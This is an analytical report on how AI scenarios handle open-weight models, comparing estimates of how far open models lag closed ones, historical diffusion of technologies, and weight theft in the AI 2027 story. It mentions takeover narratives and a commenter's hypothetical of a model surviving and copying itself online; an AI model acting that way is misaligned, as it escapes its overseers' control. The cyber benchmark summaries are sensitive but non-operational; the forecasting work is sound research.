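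In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) avoid this problem by using a separate axis for whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy. Their other two axes are whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or to something more limited and uneven, and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on putting AI to use. They keep all eight combinations, so their set includes worlds where superintelligence is easy to copy, which is close to the case missing from the 2026 British set. The copying axis doesn't specify whether developers publish their weights, but a writer can treat that as a decision within each world.

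Work published since the British update has continued to focus on rivalry between states. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. A two-power framing leaves out others who might download the models either side releases, unless writers deliberately include them.

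### Narratives that leave open models out

A scenario grid has to include some value for openness, even a muddled one, but a single narrative can omit it. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...* (2025), Andrew Dickson argues that three influential narratives omit openness, or nearly do. One is *AI 2027*, in which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe companies automating AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Capabilities do spread in that story, but through theft. The others are *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, by a writer known as joshc, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.

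By Dickson's count, *AI 2027* contains the term "open source" once, in an aside about activists, and joshc's story doesn't contain it at all. Aschenbrenner discussed open models but expected them to fall well behind because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. Dickson replied that the gap seemed to be closing, citing Epoch AI's estimate of about one year. The gap among public models is now about three months, which supports Dickson's view so far.

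Dickson doesn't oppose open-source AI or ask that scenarios centre on open models. A scenario could even have them disappear, as long as it explained how. The Centre for Future Generations followed much the same rule in its own scenarios, giving a reason wherever it foresaw no powerful open models. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, Dickson later made the same complaint about a nearly 20,000-word essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which never mentions open models. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, later wrote *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), which weighs the freedom of owning an AI outright against having no way to keep it from criminals.

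One of Dickson's three reasons why the omission matters is that the risks of open models are harder to mitigate, even if the models lag. If superintelligence is three years away, a weaker model that can still help design a virus should be available for download before then, and the stories don't explain how the world gets through that period. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the open models of 2025 to 2027 would not be good enough to make such a virus by themselves, and that few groups want one. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of, say, ten groups that want to build a supervirus and lack only the expertise. On Dickson's worry about drone assassinations, Kokotajlo pointed out that a person can fly the drone, and that a self-steering drone needs a tiny image-recognition model, not a language model.

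Kokotajlo's answer frames the dispute about viruses so that evidence could settle it, but it is less helpful for other dangers. Another commenter objected that a model able to survive and copy itself online could cause a lot of trouble without using biology.

Dickson also notes that the main characters in these narratives are American and Chinese leaders and executives who, whatever their faults, mostly want to avoid violence and keep the international order intact. Open models would also reach people who hand control to an AI for fun or profit, as well as states such as North Korea, Iran and Russia. These states could combine a year-old model with their existing armies and hackers, and might be tempted to if they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. Kokotajlo replied that a country with superintelligent AI could find and stop a terrorist group using an old open model. In the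 branch of *AI 2027* where the race continues, he thought, the leaders would realistically launch first strikes on terrorists or rival companies that posed a real threat, though few would pose one. He said the authors had very limited space and didn't think this worth including. His answer applies much better to a small group than to a state with nuclear weapons.

The dispute then turned to the lag itself. *AI 2027* describes a model in February 2028 that can plan the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that could destroy the biosphere. Dickson noted that with a one-year lag, anyone could download that ability in February 2029, and he questioned how a model could be terrifying one year and not worth mentioning the next. Kokotajlo replied that a year during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, "is so long that it means irrelevance". He thought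 superintelligent systems would by then know how to stop mirror life, or at least how to keep people safe while it wrecked the biosphere, but said he wasn't confident of this. When Dickson asked for research to support the claim, Kokotajlo referred him to the forecasts behind *AI 2027* and suggested that he write a short counter-scenario.

Kokotajlo's reasoning holds if progress is fast enough, because the capability gap depends on both the lag and the pace of progress. If automated research made progress ten times faster, today's three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and open models might well be irrelevant to who controls the world. But the lag could shrink. One commenter cited a small open model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, and warned that a single good paper might show everyone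 how to build something far more general.

The reply is weakest against Dickson's remaining reason, which concerns slowdowns. In one branch of *AI 2027*, the leading American company slows down to make its systems safe. This may reduce the danger from its own models, but it also gives open models more time to catch up before any superintelligent defender exists. The delay in that branch is short, and the public has superintelligence by mid-2028. The reply would be much harder to defend for a pause of several years, and governments considering one would need a scenario that includes open models.

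Even in the fast version, leaving out open models hides a political assumption. In a comment thread, but not in *AI 2027* itself, Kokotajlo says the world survives open models because whoever controls the superintelligence can watch everybody, using American intelligence agencies' data, and can attack groups that look dangerous. If that is how people stay safe in 2029, it would be one of the most important facts about their lives.

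## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

Dickson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much a one-year lag would matter. Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two to eight months, and much of that spread comes from how people measure it, not from disagreement about the models.

### How to calculate a lag

Raschka's calculation of December 2026 is the simplest to follow. It needs a common scale for models released years apart, so Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This index is meant for comparisons over time, whereas the tests in the company's main index change from version to version.

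The next step is to record the best score that any publicly available closed model had reached by each date. For each open-weight model, Raschka uses this record to find the first day on which a closed model matched or beat its score. The lag at release is the number of days from then until the open-weight model's weights became public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores 337, and Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so the lag at release was 64 days. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. Ergo is the best American open-weight model but not the best open-weight model overall, so its lag mainly matters to people who can't or won't use Chinese models.

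The lag today differs from the lag at release. An open model's score stays the same after release (unless someone improves the model), so its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by December 3. The lag drops again when a better open model is released, so developers who quote the lag on release day are quoting its low point. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in late July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived about 100 days later. If no other open model had passed Kimi K3 in the meantime, the lag would have climbed to about 195 days before dropping to 64. It would have averaged about 145 days over that period, about 50% more than at Kimi K3's release.

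The measured lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot announced the model on October 24, offered it through its own service, and promised the weights by November 4. Using the announcement date gives a lag of 53 days, but a hospital that needed to run the model on its own machines had to wait for the weights.

Raschka's catch-up rule favors open models. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 in January and a new one scores 350 in June. An open model that scores 301 in July is barely better than the January model, but the rule counts from the first closed model to reach 301, which is the June one, so the lag is one month. Counting from the last closed model that the open one had beaten would give a lag of six months.

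### Current estimates and why they differ

Epoch AI uses a general index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Its researchers averaged the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, so the result doesn't depend on which day they picked. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores each time, and treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This gave an average lag of four months. When they required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the average was six months.

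The scores of Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro show why either rule is defensible. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range from 148 to 159. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 fails to catch Gemini 3 Pro under the strict rule, but the difference is small enough that it could be noise.

AISI measured only hacking ability in its July 2026 study. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, website attacks and cryptography. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally require more than ten years in the field. AISI also ran each model ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

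The best open model in the study was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On the narrow tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months combines these two results and is not a margin of error. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has fewer such simulations and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. For open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

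The open models were also cheaper at advertised prices. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, an attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the $85 cost of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro succeeded occasionally, but it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier.

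AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, repeated the exercise with harder simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of them, and neither model completed the hardest. Claude Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier of June 2026, and Kimi's weights were released about five months later, in November. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

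Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in hacking is longer, at 6 to 7 months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the general index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the top open model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). This placement roughly explains the range of 6 to 7 months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

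The estimates from AISI and Epoch AI are closer than they look. AISI counts from one release to another, while Barry counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was no longer new. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were already discussing it on August 21 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Counted from that date, GLM-5.3 was about four to five and a half months behind, well within AISI's range.

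Mozilla used task length instead of test scores. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. In the same fit, time horizons double every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. These trends are a poor basis for a forecast, because matching a known result is usually easier than surpassing it and because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months.

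| Estimate | What it compares | How it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | On one day | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General index | Daily average | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and a simulated attack | Release to release | 4–7 months |
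| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | On one day | 6–7 months |

Raschka's figure is the lowest, probably because it came a month after a strong open release and used a generous rule. The other general estimates cluster around four months. Open models may be somewhat further behind in hacking than overall, but differences in timing and method could account for most of that.

### When a shorter lag hides a wider gap

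A lag measures time, but how much better the closed models are often matters more. Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model in early December, scores 368 on Raschka's scale, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 500, the lag would still have been 93 days, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached 337. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's general index, while the leaders in October had 169. This increased the lead over every open model by five points at once but did not change the lag.

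If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *D* months, and open models are *L* months behind, then closed models can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open models can. Mozilla's figures fit this formula, since a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months give a ratio of 1.74.

The ratio can rise while the lag falls. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months for 2025 to 5.5 months for July 2026, while METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from about 7 months in early 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026.

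- With a lag of 8 months and doubling every 7 months, the ratio is 2^(8/7), or about 2.2.
- With a lag of 5.5 months and doubling every 3.6 months, it is 2^(5.5/3.6), or about 2.9.

So when an open model could manage a ten-hour task, the best closed model could manage a 22-hour task in the first case and a 29-hour task in the second, even though the lag had fallen by almost a third. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because the lags and doubling times come from different sources. The lags are for hacking, while the doubling times are for mostly software tasks.

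Figures for hacking alone suggest a steadier gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gives a doubling time of roughly eight months for cyber tasks. Combined with the lag of 6 to 10 months, that gives a ratio between 1.7 and 2.4. According to the news site The Decoder, Lyptus Research later estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a lag of also 5.7 months, for a ratio of 2. So it is unclear whether the gap in hacking ability has widened.

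CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures the gap directly with a method borrowed from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. In CAISI's April 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

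Such a gap matters more for some tasks than for others. Mozilla estimated in September that both open and closed models could handle jobs of less than eight hours and that neither could handle jobs of more than twelve. By that estimate, closed models had an advantage only on jobs of eight to twelve hours, so a firm with only shorter jobs would have gained little from paying for one.

### How the measures can go wrong

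All these lags are measured against the best closed models available to the public. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI adds that they sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If a company used a model internally for five months before selling it, an open model that caught up three months after the launch would be eight months behind the company. Nobody outside the companies can measure the delay before release, and it may change as they become more cautious about releasing models.

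The choice of benchmarks matters too. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to an era. Its creators design it to separate the models of the day, and it stops doing so once nearly all the good models score close to 100%. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic work (long tasks that a model does on its own). At the start of each, a closed developer jumped ahead, and the others worked out how and caught up. By their measure, the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

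The three eras behind this halving allow only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues admit that choosing the best model of each period is subjective. The measured lag also ends when open models match the first closed model of the era, by which time closed developers have usually released something better. But the cycle matters for scenarios, because an average lag of four months can't show how far behind open models would be just after a new kind of breakthrough, when nobody else knows how to reproduce it.

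Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. In one of these, PortBench, models rewrite a software tool in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

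CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a similar contrast. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 99.5%. On PortBench they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Tuning could explain the contrast, but the mathematics problems are also too easy to separate the models, and PortBench requires long independent work, at which GLM-5.2 may simply be worse. Either way, anyone relying on the mathematics scores would badly underestimate the gap. Epoch AI found weak evidence of the same problem when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, compared with Raschka's 95 days, partly because it seemed likely to do better on tests than in practice.

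Tests can also err in the opposite direction and make open models look worse than they are. A model's score depends on how well the testers elicit its abilities, through the prompt, the tools and the amount of text it may produce while working. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI needed a prompt from Z.ai to get GLM-5.2's full mathematics scores, which were 5–10% lower without it. The effects can be much larger. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its limit from two million to ten million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). At the study's rate of progress, that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than any of the lags in the table. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, so better elicitation helps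 closed models too. But anyone can download an open model and keep working on it for months after the official tests.

Lags also vary by domain, and not always in the same direction. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were like those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its hacking was like that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model was about six months behind overall but only four in hacking. Kimi K3 seems to have lagged more in hacking than overall. It trailed by only 95 days on Raschka's general index, but in tests for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, which involved turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

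A developer can change one lag without changing the others. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three simulated networks, so it evidently kept considerable hacking ability.

The evidence for other domains is thinner. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla found Kimi K3 ahead at building web pages but 92 points behind Claude Fable 5 in expert-graded professional work, meaning graders would prefer Fable 5 about 63% of the time. Biology matters a great deal for misuse, but there is little evidence beyond a report in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months"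 behind. A scenario about engineered viruses shouldn't present the lag for hacking as a measured lag for biology.

### Which number to use in a scenario

Epoch AI's estimate of four to six months is the best default for a story about when ordinary businesses can download a model as good as today's best public ones, because it averages over the release cycle and covers many kinds of work. Raschka's 93 days is right for a story set in early December 2026, but it would mislead if applied to every year up to 2030. For stories that need American models, the better figure is 177 days, which is how far behind Ergo was on December 3.

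If the story depends on one dangerous ability, the lag for that ability matters more than any general figure. For hacking, the lag is 4 to 7 months from the closed model's release to the open model's. The writer should test the plot at the short end as well, because defenders have to finish preparing before the first capable open model arrives. If a company shares its model with defenders before selling it, they have that extra time to prepare too. The gap to the newest closed model doesn't affect the date an open model crosses a fixed danger threshold, but it does affect how well defenders with better models can respond.

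A scenario about a contest between companies or states should use the gap in capability, preferably measured against unreleased models. The writer can calculate this gap as a ratio from a chosen lag and doubling time, but shouldn't hold the ratio constant if progress speeds up.

The figures in the table don't suit a story about individuals using their own computers, because the best open models need expensive servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A teenager with a home computer might therefore get an ability several months after a well-funded criminal group does, so a scenario that includes both needs a separate date for each.

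## How fast earlier technologies spread

The lags measured so far come from only a few years of language models, a short record for projecting to 2030. Scenario writers can also look at how fast other technologies spread. This is called reference-class forecasting, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s to correct overoptimistic plans. Someone estimating when a new railway tunnel will open would first ignore the details of the plan and look up how late earlier tunnels opened. They would then adjust that figure for anything unusual about the new tunnel.

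The method suits tunnels because many similar ones have been built. Model weights are harder to classify. They are a computer file, the product of an expensive industrial process, a possible weapon, and a general-purpose tool like electricity, and the recorded times for technologies in these classes to spread range from a week to more than a century. It helps to ask separately how long it takes to copy the file, to build an equivalent without it, to run the model, and to use it well.

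### Copying the file

In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) reports that the weights were on the open internet a week later. Copying a file takes no skill and almost no money, so access stays restricted only until someone who has the file decides to share it.

EternalBlue was a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to exploit a flaw in Windows. The agency warned Microsoft that it had lost control of the tool, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, and Microsoft issued a fix on March 14, 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool on April 14. Twenty-eight days later, on May 12, the WannaCry attack used it to hit more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, by the count in Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018).

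Secrecy determined how fast the tool spread. Hardly anyone outside the NSA could use it until it leaked, after which anyone could get it in an afternoon. Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, points out that Microsoft's fix had effectively disclosed the flaw before the leak. Yet the mass attack came only after the leak, which suggests that a working tool helped the attackers more than knowledge of the flaw did. Without the leak, they might still have written their own tool by the summer.

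Model weights are as easy to copy as the leaked exploits, and closed weights also depend on secrecy. But WannaCry followed the leak by 28 days, which is probably a fast case. An early count in Fortune (2017) put the leak at several dozen exploits or more, and people mostly remember EternalBlue, the one behind WannaCry. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack, so the speed may reflect a state's skills. Unlike the best models, EternalBlue also ran on ordinary computers.

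Governments tried to stop strong encryption from spreading. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how people could exchange encrypted messages without already sharing a secret key, and the agency kept the method to itself. Three researchers at MIT found the same method in 1977 and published it. The US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that put strong encryption on home computers, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Supporters also printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. The government lifted most of the export controls in January 2000.

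Public-key encryption took decades to come into wide use, though copying it was never what slowed it down. PGP, an email encryption program, came out fourteen years after the RSA method was published, partly because the home computers of the 1980s were too slow. Encrypted connections did not reach half of web page loads until around 2017.

Model weights, like encryption software, are easy to copy and in strong commercial demand. But one programmer could write PGP, whereas no lone programmer could afford to train a frontier model. The encryption case is therefore good evidence that governments can't recall a published file, but poor evidence about whether they could prevent the next training run.

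### Building it again

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, the Soviet Union in August 1949, and Britain in October 1952. Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of a book by the historian David Holloway, gives a best estimate that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that spying saved it two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports estimates that it saved about two years.

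The Soviet Union needed uranium and plutonium as well as a bomb design. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that in August 1945 the country didn't know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which saved a year on their first experimental reactor. Even though they had the American design, they had to shut a reactor for a year because of problems with plutonium production. The project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, had originally aimed for a bomb in 1947.

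The bomb's spread also depended on demand. A British report that judged a bomb feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a crash programme on August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked. British scientists had helped build the American bomb as allies, but their government didn't decide to make its own until January 1947, and Britain finished its bomb three years after the Soviet Union.

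A thief who takes a model's weights gets the equivalent of a finished bomb and skips all of this. The nuclear record better fits a thief who gets only the training methods, or a rival who has just learned that something is possible. Such a rival still needs chips, just as a bomb program needs uranium. But scarcity can be temporary. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but other countries found plenty once they looked. Four years is also probably too long a forecast because, as Toner notes, the cost of a fixed AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of material needed for a bomb did not.

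Early language models are a closer match, though a dated one. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traced what happened after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model after seven months. Meta took 23 months to share the weights of OPT-175B, a model as good as GPT-3, and researchers had to apply for them. The lag is now a few months, so neither figure is a forecast for 2027, but the reasons for the delays may still apply then.

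DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks their main obstacle was not realising how useful it would be, much as Soviet leaders underestimated the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. For developers in general, the main obstacle was computing power, followed by experienced staff. Both requirements fell quickly between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Cottier estimated that the cost of the final training run fell from $12 million to $1.7 million, and the total cost of computing, including experiments, from $49 million to $6 million. The core team shrank from 25 people to 11. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models that each took more computing power to train than GPT-3.

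Secrecy also slowed the spread somewhat here. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back a paper of its own for nine months. Cottier also estimated that if the key papers had never appeared, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. These figures don't apply to stolen weights, because Cottier left out theft and leaks, which didn't seem to have played a part.

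### Running it

Published information is of little use to people who lack the equipment and skill to apply it. Biologists published the genetic sequence of poliovirus in 1981, and anyone with access to a university library could copy it, but it was 2002 before a team in New York announced that it had made live virus from synthetic DNA. The delay came from the price of DNA synthesis and the need for tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. Synthesis then became much cheaper. In 2017 a Canadian team reported making horsepox, a far larger virus, for about $100,000, but its members were experienced virologists.

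Running model weights also takes expensive machines, but much less tacit knowledge. Anyone can rent the hardware by the hour, and the software is free. Cottier judged in 2022 that one excellent computer science graduate, given three months, could get BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, running independently. A day's output of 150 million words would cost about $240 in computing. Even the largest deployment Cottier thought viable would cost only about a fifth as much as developing the model.

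For an organisation that can pay for a server, a forecast of weeks or a few months makes more sense than one of 21 years. People with only a home computer have to wait longer, until a smaller model can do the same job.

### Using it well

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated how long after an invention each country began using it, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average was 45 years. They inferred the starting date from the shape of later growth, which is steep soon after a technology arrives and then levels off. In their 2008 draft, for example, they dated the invention of steam and motor ships to an American patent of 1788 and estimated that the United States adopted these ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

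Newer inventions have spread faster. In the draft, a technology invented ten years after another took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found that technologies took an average of 41 years after invention to reach a country. The average was 119 years for ships, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G phone networks.

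Part of this acceleration comes from the choice of start date. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in 2009 but electric cars from a 1973 prototype. This gives electric cars a delay of 37 years, though hardly anyone could buy one for most of that time. Similarly, an AI forecaster who counts from the first research paper on language models will get a much longer delay than one who counts from the launch of ChatGPT.

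A country can also adopt a technology but barely use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. Their estimate for 4G is 135%, but it counts everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that adoption levels vary about five times as much between countries as incomes do.

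Michael Horowitz's theory of military diffusion helps explain who adopts an innovation first. According to a review of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, how an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to adopt it. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but need little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers need a lot of money and reorganisation, and most countries preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Suicide bombing costs little but is hard for established groups to adopt. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not.

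Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. Horowitz expected military uses to spread quickly if they stayed close to commercial products, and slowly if the computing became too expensive for all but the richest. He also warns that inventing a technology doesn't guarantee using it well. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted it to carry spotter planes for its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield.

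Open weights remove most of the cost of getting a model, but not the cost of running it. The remaining barrier is organisational, which by Horowitz's logic favours small new groups over large old ones. A start-up or an extortion gang can build its whole routine around a model within weeks, while a hospital must first change its record systems, staff rules and insurance.

AI could still spread faster than the long-run record suggests, because earlier inventions couldn't do much of the reorganising that their adoption required. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas an AI agent can rewrite a company's software. There is no past case from which to estimate how much time that saves.

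### What each class predicts

| Past case | What the clock measures | Time | Where it fits model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama leak | Restricted release to public copy | 1 week | Copying the file |
| EternalBlue | Leak to mass attack | 4 weeks | Simple uses by skilled attackers |
| GPT-3, DeepMind | Publication to a better model | 7 months | Rebuilding by a rich rival; now history |
| GPT-3, Meta | Publication to an equal model with shared weights | 23 months | Rebuilding by an open developer; now history |
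| Atomic bomb | American test to Soviet and British tests | 4 and 7 years | Rebuilding when chips are scarce; probably too slow |
| Encryption | Published method to free home program | 14 years | Running on home computers; too slow |
| Synthetic poliovirus | Published sequence to live virus | 21 years | Running when it takes rare skills; too slow for most models |
| Long-run adoption | Invention to use in the average country | 41–45 years | Reorganising an economy; possibly too slow |

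The steps mostly happen one after another, so a scenario writer should add up the delays for each actor instead of picking one class for everything. An extortion gang might wait a few months for a good open hacking model and then need a few weeks to start using it. A national health service would spend years reorganising, so those few months would hardly matter. In 2017 the attackers were ready 28 days after EternalBlue leaked, and many of their victims had still not installed a fix that Microsoft had released 59 days before the attack.

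## Theft of model weights in AI scenarios

In stories about an AI race between states, the country in second place usually catches up by stealing the leader's weights. Theft suits this kind of plot because the thief gets a finished capability all at once, whereas Soviet engineers needed years to build an atomic bomb even with the American design. Only one new actor gets the capability, so the story stays a contest between two sides. And if nobody notices the theft, the leader keeps planning around a lead it no longer has.

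The case that model weights could really be stolen has four premises. First, a file of only a few terabytes can take hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Second, states want the weights for their armies and economies. Third, the companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state. Fourth, a stolen model speeds up the thief's own AI research, so the benefit outlasts the model. Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, but the other three need evidence.

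### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain's models are already speeding up its research. Chinese intelligence agencies think they can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. So China's leaders must either steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that may also be better guarded.

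By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more chips) and is only a little worse than the best human hackers. OpenBrain does not release the model publicly but shows it to US officials in February. The President decides against nationalising the company and only adds security requirements to its defence contract. China steals the weights before the new requirements take effect. A monitoring AI detects the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. Russia also tries to steal the model, but too late. Its spies regularly obtain American algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use to Russia because it has no major AI project.

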